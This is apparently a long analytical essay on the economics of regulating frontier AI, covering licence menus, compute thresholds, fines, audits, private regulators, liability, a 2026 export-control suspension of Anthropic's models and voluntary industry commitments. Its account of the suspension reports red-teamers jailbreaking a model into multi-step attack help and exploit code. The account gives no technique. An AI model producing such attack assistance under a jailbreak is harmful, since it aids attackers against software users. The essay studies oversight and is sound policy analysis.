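Singh and colleagues prove that when regulators can see only what a model does and not how it works inside, some limits leave a gap that no combination of fees and rewards can close, even with an honest test and a clear threshold.

In their set-up, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses one licence from a menu. Each licence states the highest price the developer may charge, depending on how its model does in testing. The developer knows how its model tends to behave, but the regulator sees only a sample. The aim is a menu that meets two conditions:

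- **Obedience:** a developer that breaks the requirement can't expect to earn back the fee from any licence, so it stays out.
- **Feasibility:** a developer that meets the requirement can expect to earn more than the fee from at least one licence, so it enters.

By the theorem, such a menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant behaviours is a credal set, meaning closed and convex. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, as when a rate of exactly 10% counts as a breach. "Convex" means any random mixture of two non-compliant behaviours is also non-compliant.

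A menu of licences that keeps out two non-compliant developers also keeps out any mixture of them, because the mixture's expected income is a weighted average of theirs. Suppose the fee is 10 and the two developers each expect at most 10 from every licence. A developer that sends half its requests to each of their models then also expects at most 10. If the law regards this mixture as compliant, the menu has excluded a compliant developer. Conversely, when the non-compliant set is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate it from any given compliant developer, and the regulator can design a licence that pays only on the compliant side.

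Limits with several separate parts often fail this condition. Suppose harmful answers must stay below 10% in biology and below 10% in cyber.

| Service | Biology | Cyber | Separate limits of 10% | Sum of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18% | 0% | Fails | 18% |
| Model B | 0% | 18% | Fails | 18% |
| Even random mixture | 9% | 9% | Passes | 18% |

The mixture passes even though the developer has improved neither model. A limit on the sum of the two rates avoids this flaw, because mixing leaves the sum at 18%. If the sum must stay below 10%, all three services fail.

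Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator facing this problem can extend the ban to every mixture of non-compliant behaviours. In the example, if each test question belongs to only one field, the two separate limits become a requirement that the two rates add up to less than 10%. Half of the combinations that used to pass now fail, including rates of 6% and 6%. A limit on the sum also lets a developer have nearly 10% harmful answers in biology if it has almost none in cyber. The regulator can give biology more weight, but it can't guarantee a separate maximum for each field without either leaving the gap open or excluding some compliant developers.

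How much this matters in practice depends on what the regulator can see. An evaluator inside the company could test models A and B separately and reject both. Mixing models can also be a real safety measure. If the developer sent biology requests to model B and cyber requests to model A, the harmful rate would fall to zero in both fields. Fable 5 already redirects some requests to a different model based on their subject. Singh and colleagues tested their approach on fairness and on models that rely on misleading patterns in data, so its performance on dangerous capabilities is unknown. The warning still applies to the many company policies that set separate thresholds for biology, cyber and other dangers.

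### Precise rules and broad duties

Under a rule such as "no more than 10²⁵ operations", a developer knows exactly whether it complies, but it also knows how close to the limit it can go. Companies that lawfully avoid a rule often do so by arranging their affairs so that a product or activity falls outside the legal definition.

A developer could stay under a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations by splitting a model's training in two. Suppose it pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and later trains it with another 5 × 10²⁴. If the law treats these as separate training runs, neither reaches the threshold, although the finished model has used 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Counting all the compute in a model's history would prevent this, but a specialist that makes a tiny change to another developer's large model would then exceed the threshold too. The financial conditions in Anthropic's framework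 would exempt most such specialists, but they would also give a large company a reason to put a project into a separate firm with little revenue, unless the law counts the whole corporate group.

A developer will find it much harder to avoid a broad duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care against serious misuse, by reclassifying its work. A court can ask why the developer stopped just short of a testing threshold, or why it divided one project in two. But the developer has to guess what the court will consider reasonable, and how that uncertainty affects compliance depends on how large it is.

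Suppose each unit of reduction in a dangerous ability costs a developer $1 million, and falling short of the required level carries an expected penalty of $5 million. If the law requires exactly 3 units, the developer reduces the ability by 3 units. Now suppose the court might require anything from 2 to 4 units, with every level equally likely. Each unit between 2 and 4 lowers the chance of a breach by 50 percentage points, which cuts the expected penalty by $2.5 million, so the developer reduces the ability by 4 units. If the court might instead require anything from 0 to 6 units, each unit lowers the chance by only about 17 points. That cuts the expected penalty by about $0.83 million, which is less than the unit costs, so the developer makes no reduction.

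The average requirement is 3 units and the penalty is the same in all three cases. Slightly vague wording makes the developer do more than required, and it may block legitimate requests as a precaution. Very vague wording makes it give up on complying. An agency can therefore improve compliance by publishing examples and guidance that narrow the range, even if it never raises the penalty or states an exact limit. A developer would also learn from the guidance how to get back into compliance. Anthropic could obey the vague June 2026 order by switching off its models, but it presumably had little idea what fix would satisfy the government.

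Legislators can combine the two forms by using a precise threshold to decide which developers the law covers and a broader judgement to decide what those developers must do. The June framework and the compute filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* both work roughly this way. Because crossing the threshold leads to an examination rather than an automatic ban, the threshold can be fairly low, and developers have less to gain by staying just under it.

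Amodei would also keep existing civil liability alongside the specific rules. Mynavi News reports his view that a company should be liable for harm it causes through lack of care, even if it has followed every AI regulation. A safe harbour would instead protect any developer that met the stated standard from liability. This would make more developers willing to meet the standard, but it would give them less reason to act on a danger the standard didn't cover. Under Amodei's approach, developers would still have a legal reason to fix such a danger, but they couldn't be sure that passing every test was enough to avoid liability.

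## How enforcement affects compliance

A developer deciding whether to break a limit has to estimate the chance of getting caught and the penalty that would follow. Inspections and audits make getting caught more likely, while fines and withdrawal orders determine how severe the penalty is. Liability increases both, because it makes the developer pay for harm and gives injured people a reason to investigate.

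### Fines

The European Union's AI Act and three US state laws allow fines on developers of the most advanced models. The state laws are California's Senate Bill 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three follow the same basic template.

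| Law | Maximum fine | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the Act's duties for general-purpose models, or obstructing the European Commission |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Missing or false disclosures, unreported incidents, breaking the developer's own safety framework |
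| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Much the same failures as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Much the same, plus failing to arrange an independent audit |

None of these laws fines a developer simply because its model has a dangerous ability. The state laws punish developers for failing to follow required processes, although a company that writes a capability limit into its published framework can be fined for breaking it. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the fines (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

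The EU rule comes closest to punishing developers for a model's capabilities. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission fine developers that ignore a measure it has requested under Article 93, such as reducing a serious risk or taking a model off the market. The Commission could therefore fine a developer that kept selling a dangerous model after a request to withdraw it.

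When a company is growing fast, a fine capped at a percentage of the previous year's turnover is small relative to its current revenue. Financial Express gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion, so the maximum fine of 3% would be about $138 million. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, so that fine would have equalled about a day and a half of revenue. The six-week delay in the earlier worked example cost $0.8 billion, nearly six times as much as the fine. A developer that cared only about profit would rather pay the fine than accept that delay, even if it was certain to be caught.

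A slow investigation could make the fine much larger if the cap depends on revenue in the year before the decision. The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page refers to "the preceding financial year" without saying what it precedes, but EU competition law uses similar wording for the year before the Commission's decision. On that reading, the $138 million cap applies to a decision made in 2026. A decision in 2027 would use 2026 revenue, which had already reached about $33.2 billion by the end of September, so the cap would be at least $1 billion.

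For a small company, the €15 million alternative matters more, because it exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with turnover of €30 million, it could take half a year's revenue. The state fines are the same for everyone, so they matter less to large companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes. A prosecutor could count several violations, but it would take hundreds to match the cost of a serious delay.

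### Inspection and independent audit

Inspecting more models can raise the expected penalty for a breach even if the maximum fine stays the same. If officials inspect half of all new models and find 60% of the breaches in those they inspect, they catch 30% of breaches. With a fine of $138 million, the expected penalty is about $41 million. If they inspected every model, the expected penalty would double to about $83 million.

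Developers also need a reason not to refuse inspectors access. Under Article 101, refusal carries the same maximum fine as a breach of the Act's other duties. Since refusal is obvious and inspectors might miss a breach, a developer that fears only the fine does better to let them in. But if a failed inspection also leads to a withdrawal costing $500 million, a developer that admits inspectors has a 60% chance of losing $638 million, an expected cost of about $383 million, while one that refuses pays only the $138 million fine. Refusal therefore has to carry a similar risk of withdrawal.

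Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to hire independent private auditors to check their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step from transparency to verification, because earlier laws relied mainly on what developers wrote about themselves. The requirement applies from January 2028 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

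An Illinois audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily. Even if audits caught every breach, the expected fine for a first violation would be no more than $1 million, so most of the pressure on a large developer would have to come from customers, investors and staff who read the published report.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor may lose the client by being strict. Leniency carries little risk for the auditor unless somebody later discovers what it missed.

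### Private regulators and how to pay them

In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies have to buy oversight from competing private regulators. The government licenses these regulators, which may be able to fine companies or revoke their licences. Competition is supposed to encourage the regulators to develop better ways of detecting unsafe work.

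One way to pay private regulators is a bounty for each violation they find. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) compare this with "vigilant" payments, which every regulator receives but has to return if it fails to catch unsafe companies. In their model, a careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a lax one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax regulator never catches any. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to work safely.

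The table gives each regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2 units. Companies compete in pairs. Under the vigilant scheme, a regulator facing two unsafe companies keeps its payment only if it catches both, which a careful regulator does 36% of the time.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
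| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With bounties below about 1.67 units, a lax regulator always earns more than a careful one. Above that, careful work pays for itself only while companies are unsafe. Companies soon learn to behave safely under a careful regulator, which then finds no violations and has no income. The regulator stops spending on detection, and the companies go back to unsafe work.

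Vigilant payments reward a regulator for deterring violations as well as for finding them. If companies are safe only under a careful regulator, that regulator earns 0.2 and a lax one earns nothing. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. No regulators remained careful in the long run under bounties, but many did under vigilant payments, and unsafe work became less common. It didn't disappear, because a lax regulator could earn 1.2 once companies were always safe.

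In this model, a regulator punishes an unsafe company by slowing it to half the speed of a safe one, which could lose it the lead in a race to market. A heavier sanction can make up for a lower detection rate, as in the compliance inequality. But too high a detection rate also deters risks that would benefit society, and a rate of about 60% best balanced deterring harmful risks with allowing beneficial ones. A government regulator with the same detection rate deterred more of the harmful risk-taking than the private market did, but it also slowed far more harmless work.

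A serious weakness of vigilant payments is that the government has to find out what the private regulators missed. The model assumes that it always does. If it discovered only some misses, a lax regulator could still keep its 1.2 units, and careful work would pay better only if the government discovered more than 83% of misses. Raising the payment to 5 units would lower that figure to 20%, at much greater expense. A government that lacks the skill to inspect AI models itself may also struggle to tell which private regulators are good.

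Bova and colleagues warn that few firms may want to become regulators if one missed violation could ruin them, and that AI companies might prefer to hire lenient regulators or buy promising ones outright. Nobody knows what detection rate real regulators would achieve. A regulator paid only through bounties earns nothing from safe companies, so it has a reason to exaggerate or invent violations.

In the model, regulators have no reason to be careful if their pay doesn't depend on results. This also suggests a weakness in the Illinois scheme, because an audit fee is close to a flat payment unless the auditor can lose money or reputation for missing a breach.

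### Liability

Under liability, the penalty depends on the damage. If a model contributes to an attack that costs its victims $2 billion, a court could in principle make the developer pay far more than any of the fines above. The developer may be unlikely to pay, though, because victims have to trace the attack to a particular model and show that the developer was at fault. A $2 billion claim with a 5% chance of success adds $100 million to the expected penalty.

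Audits and incident reports can make developers more likely to be held liable by giving victims evidence, even if victims can't sue under the reporting law. The Illinois law, for example, gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, but a published audit might still help someone bring an ordinary negligence claim. A developer can't pay more than it owns, whether in damages or fines, so liability is a much weaker deterrent against catastrophic harm.

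### The power to block or withdraw a model

A withdrawal order immediately reduces a developer's current revenue, while a turnover-based fine depends on the previous year's revenue, which is lower if the company is growing. If Fable 5 would have added 10% to Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, each day without it cost the company about $13 million. Over 18 days the loss would be about $230 million, well above the largest fine the EU could impose based on the company's 2025 turnover.

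Contracts can increase that loss. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane advises customers to negotiate remedies in case a government order takes a model away: lower fees, help with moving to another model and eventually a right to terminate. A developer that agreed would owe its customers these remedies for every long suspension. Blocking a model before release avoids this disruption, because nobody has built a business on it yet. Withdrawal also works poorly against open-weight models, since no order can recall copies people have already downloaded.

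Neither power makes a breach easier to detect. Officials still need a test result, an inspection or a tip, and in June 2026 the US government acted on a tip.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave several agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme for early government access to powerful models. Under the text the White House published, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, and developers can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will use these models first.

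The 30-day limit on the government's access was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order set no penalty for developers that don't take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to participate or if the review is too short to find the risks. Developers that do participate may face more probing questions about their training data and safety tests.

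The order's promise not to create a mandatory licence is only that "nothing in this section" authorises one. It leaves in place any powers the government has under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing, before the voluntary scheme existed.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

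Outside testers soon found weaknesses. The head of the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that his group found a way to get malicious answers to single questions within hours, and that after two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers used another method to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly shared its findings with the administration, which worried about China getting access, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026).

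The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from the models without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could get the models. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use the models remotely and Anthropic doesn't export them in the usual sense.

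Anthropic complied that evening despite those doubts. Spencer Fane says the company had roughly 90 minutes. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute, and Willison (2026) records that Fable 5 stopped responding at 9:59 p.m., about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

Anthropic's own tests suggested that the danger was small. All eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and the government relaxed the controls in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a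 list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July.

News reports disagree about how long the suspension lasted. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives two weeks, while DW gives about three. According to the dates Anthropic published, the export controls lasted 18 days, and customers were without Fable 5 for between 18 and 19 days. Some later reports describe Mythos 5 as still restricted in July. The export controls had ended by then, but Anthropic had only ever offered Mythos 5 to vetted users and was still working with the government to give more users access.

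Anthropic paid no fine. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June records three commitments by the company:

- to look for security risks in its models and fix them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement also burdens its customers. The company also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing resources for joint research.

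The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. This resembles Winston Harrington's enforcement scheme, in which a first breach brings closer attention but no fine. A firm in Harrington's scheme knows how to escape that attention, but Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for new controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

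### The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the White House had asked it to restrict. It first offered Sol and two smaller models to around 20 approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Next Web (2026) describes this as going beyond the voluntary scheme in the June order, which asked only for early access and help in choosing partners.

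OpenAI's own policy didn't clearly require such a narrow release. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that the model had found flaws in two web browsers' code but had not built a complete working attack by itself, which kept it below the "Critical" level. OpenAI still thought there was enough uncertainty to justify a phased release. It accepted the government's restriction as a short-term step and the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks."

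OpenAI was evidently trying to avoid a longer delay. Having only 20 customers for a few weeks would cost it much less than a withdrawal like Anthropic's. It may also have agreed in order to help shape the permanent scheme, which it was discussing with the administration.

### Whether unpredictable enforcement works

Both companies did what the government asked. In September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Judged by compliance, a sudden and severe intervention was very effective, and it may have influenced a second developer without further effort by the government.

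But obeying officials is different from keeping to a published limit. A limit deters a developer only if breaking it makes punishment more likely. Suppose a withdrawal costs P, and the government orders one with probability π if the developer breaks the limit and with probability q if the developer keeps to it. Compliance is then worthwhile only if

c ≤ (π − q) × P

where c is the cost of complying. With P at $230 million, π at 50% and q at zero, the developer will spend up to $115 million on compliance. If q rises to 40%, it will spend only $23 million, because most of the danger remains whatever it does. It would do better to spend its money on good relations with the people who decide.

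The June case gave developers some reason to think that q is well above zero. Anthropic had reportedly tested Fable 5 with the government and obtained its approval, but still lost the product three days after launch. It was also in a dispute with the administration, which had put it on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A column in Business Standard raises the possibility that the order was partly strong-arming. Officials may have had good security reasons that they couldn't disclose, but without knowing those reasons, other developers couldn't tell what to do differently.

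Unpredictable enforcement can also discourage developers from reporting flaws. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its safeguards and believes that reporting it carries a 20% chance of a withdrawal costing $230 million. The expected cost of reporting is then $46 million. If the developer says nothing, there is a 30% chance that officials hear about the flaw from someone else, and a 50% chance that they then order a withdrawal. The expected cost of saying nothing is about $35 million, so the developer keeps quiet. If the government promised lenient treatment for flaws that developers report and repair quickly, and this cut the chance of withdrawal to 5%, the expected cost of reporting would fall to about $12 million.

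Officials could make such a promise more credible by agreeing in advance which flaws are serious. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic would benefit from a scale that makes its own case look minor, so someone who doesn't sell models should probably have the final say on the scores.

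It is too early to tell whether developers have become less candid. After the suspension, Anthropic promised more disclosure, including rapid reports of serious jailbreaks to the government, and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks they find. These promises are some evidence that the order did not simply lead developers to hide information. But a developer that promises to report everything it finds can still look less hard, and the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments to the government remain secret. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects compliance across the industry.

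Outside testing gives developers less reason to hide flaws, even when officials are unpredictable. In the example, if the chance that someone else reveals the flaw rises from 30% to 60%, silence costs $69 million and reporting becomes cheaper. Independent auditors and the internal whistleblower channels that the Illinois law requires can help raise that chance. In the June case, Amazon's report reached the government no later than three days after launch, so a developer in Anthropic's position could not have counted on keeping such a flaw secret for long.

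## Why developers accept limits they are not forced to accept

No law required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, or Anthropic to delay its next model in November. The compliance inequality expressed the value of such restraint as a single number, m. But m combines several motives that respond to different events. A developer that complies to prevent a law may stop once the law looks unlikely, while one that complies out of conviction should continue.

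### Telling the motives apart

| Motive | What would show it at work |
|---|---|
| Forestalling harsher law | Promises appear while a bill is advancing and lapse after it fails |
| Legal protection | Developers join a scheme when it starts to reduce their liability and leave when it stops |
| Customers and contracts | Developers that sell to banks, hospitals and governments adopt the limit first, in the form those buyers ask for |
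| Reputation | Developers keep the promises that outsiders can check and neglect the others |
| Staff pressure | Managers change a decision after employees object or threaten to leave |
| Conviction | A developer keeps a costly limit even when nobody outside would learn of a breach |

These motives are hard to separate because they often lead to the same decision. OpenAI may have restricted GPT-5.6 both to avoid a government order and to stay on good terms with a large customer. Staff pressure might explain why OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, but its managers may have agreed with them at once. Records showing that managers had first wanted to go ahead would be evidence of pressure.

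Conviction is the hardest motive to establish, because any restraint that outsiders hear about can also improve a company's reputation. Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on the day it announced its delay. Better evidence would be a costly decision that a company never meant to make public but that came out years later in a lawsuit.

Some developers now ask for binding rules, which suggests that avoiding them is not their only aim. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois law that requires outside audits. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a testing regime should develop gradually, but by June 2026 it wanted mandatory tests. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements.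 However, a company may also support a mild law to avoid a severe one, or a national law to avoid dealing with fifty states.

### The threat of a law

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled forestalling in pollution control in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement, and both know that the legislature may impose a mandatory rule if they fail to agree. The firm accepts if the agreement costs no more than it expects the law to cost, given the chance that the law never passes.

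Suppose a law would cost a developer $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing. The developer will accept a voluntary limit that costs up to $30 million if it would prevent the law.

A voluntary limit may also achieve more for the same money, because the developer can choose the cheapest method. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a law that would remove 10 units of a dangerous ability at $10 million each, while voluntary measures would cost $6 million a unit. The law's expected cost to the developer is $30 million, so the developer will offer to remove up to 5 units voluntarily. Waiting for the law would remove 3 units on average, so a government that cares only about the average should accept anything above 3. Where the agreement falls between 3 and 5 depends on bargaining power. If the chance of a law drops to 10%, the range drops to between 1 and about 1.7 units.

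Segerson and Miceli likewise found that a voluntary agreement can be good or bad for the environment, depending on the strength of the threat and on bargaining power. In the example, even the best agreement achieves only half of what the law would have achieved if passed.

The threat of a law gives each developer less reason to pledge when several developers share it. Suppose there are five, and each one's pledge lowers the chance of a law by 4 percentage points. If all five pledge, the chance falls from 30% to 10%, which is worth $20 million to each of them. But each developer's own pledge is worth only $4 million to it. If a pledge costs $10 million, they would all gain by pledging together, but each would do better still by letting the others pledge without it. A government can avoid this problem by threatening only the developers that refuse.

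### Schemes without sanctions

Signing an agreement is also easier than keeping to it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examines this problem in Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. The industry's trade association launched it after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged public trust in chemical companies. Members had to adopt codes of environmental and safety practice, but the programme had no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

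King and Lenox used federal data on toxic emissions to compare members of the programme with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to take part. Members didn't improve faster than non-members after joining, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

A voluntary scheme attracts poor performers when nobody checks its members, because they share its good reputation whether or not they do the work. The same could happen with AI pledges. Developers with weak safeguards would gain the most from signing, and careful developers would gain less because signing would no longer distinguish them.

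The chemical industry's experience is compatible with Segerson and Miceli's theory. Fear of regulation can lead a whole industry to sign a voluntary agreement. It does much less to make each company keep its promise, because legislators can see who has signed but can't easily see who has complied.

### Penalties only for those who pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes penalising only developers that promise to work safely and then break the promise. If a government punished every developer that takes risks, it might stop some risks worth taking.

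In one model, two teams race to develop an AI system. In each round, a team chooses either safe work, which costs 1 unit, or unsafe work, which is free and 1.5 times as fast. Unsafe work may lead to a disaster in which the team loses everything it has earned. The teams share a benefit of 4 units a round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A team that works safely needs about 100 rounds to finish.

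The table gives one team's average profit per round, calculated from these figures, when unsafe work carries a 50% risk of disaster.

| | Other team works safely | Other team works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Team works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team works unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma.

With these speeds, the dilemma exists only when the risk of disaster is between 33% and about 78%. Above that range, teams learn to work safely without any rule. Below it, the two teams together earn more by taking the risk. At a 10% risk, for example, two unsafe teams earn 69.3 each, compared with 51 for two safe ones. A penalty on all unsafe work would prevent that gain, which is what Han and colleagues mean by over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by punishing unsafe work only when the risk is high, but early in a technology's life nobody knows how high the risk is.

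Han and colleagues therefore add a choice before the race:

1. Each team decides whether to commit to working safely. The commitment takes effect only if both agree.
2. If a team commits and then works unsafely, the other team or an outside institution slows it down.
3. A team that refuses to commit can work unsafely without any penalty.

The teams most willing to commit to working safely work unsafely if the other side refuses to commit, so a refuser can't exploit a careful rival. At a 50% risk, the refuser earns 38.5 instead of the 76.2 it would earn if its rival stayed careful, while two teams that commit earn 51 each, minus the cost of making the commitment. Anthropic's policy has had a similar condition since February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

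Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams that tended to copy the more successful ones. At low risk, most teams openly refused to commit and took the risk. In the lower part of the dilemma range, most committed, worked safely and punished cheats. At high risk, most worked safely without a commitment. The scheme produced the best outcome for the teams at each level of risk, without the regulator having to know that level. Results were similar whether the other team or an institution imposed the penalty.

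The penalty still has to be severe enough to deter cheating. In the simulation, some teams that promised safety and then ignored it survived when punishing them slowed the punisher just as much. The simulation also assumes that teams notice a breach, and it covers only short races between pairs of teams.

A larger problem for dangerous capabilities is that the model includes only the teams' own profits. In a disaster, the unsafe team loses its earnings, but nobody else is harmed. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth about two and a half times the prize, two safe teams would be better for society even at a 10% risk, and the freedom to refuse would let developers take a risk that other people bear. The argument for voluntary commitments is therefore much stronger for products that might fail their own buyers than for models that might help someone make a weapon.

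California's Senate Bill 53 already penalises large developers that break the promises in their own published frameworks, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as a deceptive practice.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. None of the commitments capped model capabilities, so they are evidence about how companies treat voluntary promises in general.

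In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. A company received a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores before discussing the rest.

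The average score was 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none received full marks. The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and the results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure is possible with that many zeros. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, where they scored 92.2%, partly because half of them made no models that generate sound or images and received the points anyway.

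All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. One would expect this pattern if reputation and sales were the main motives. But Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and a company may protect its weights well while hiding the details from potential thieves. Except for public reporting, the companies also hadn't promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments.

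The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company might have tested its models and reported the results without signing. To find out, researchers would need scores from before 2023, or from similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise and that companies report on each one within about six months.

A second round of scoring could test the theory that companies comply to forestall regulation. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, so in 2023 they had reason to expect a law. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, just after the scoring period ended. If fear of regulation was the main motive, scores should have fallen over the next year, especially on the commitments that cost the most and impress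 customers the least.

### The White House accord of 2026

In the White House accord of September 2026, leading companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Researchers can't score a company against a standard that doesn't exist yet, so they first need to check whether the companies establish the standards.

Two months later, OpenAI proposed its perplexity ceiling and Anthropic announced its delay, but neither step gave the companies a common rule. The delay is weak evidence that the accord works, because Anthropic had already told investors about an earlier delay and had its own reasons for another.

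### The European code of practice

Every developer that sells a general-purpose AI model in the European Union has to meet the AI Act's requirements. Following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show that it has, though not the only one. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

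The European Commission's first list of signatories to the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral, but none of the large Chinese developers. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected strongly to the rest, especially the part on copyright.

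A company that signs the code gets a clearer idea of what the Commission will accept, and it should have less paperwork, because officials concentrate on whether it follows the code. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. But a signatory can still be fined if it breaks the Act.

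Legal protection is therefore a plausible motive for signing, and the EU gives up little by offering it, since signatories remain bound by the law. A wish to forestall legislation is less plausible, because the Act was already in force. The Commission couldn't fine developers under these rules until August 2026, so the companies that signed a year earlier weren't avoiding an immediate fine either.

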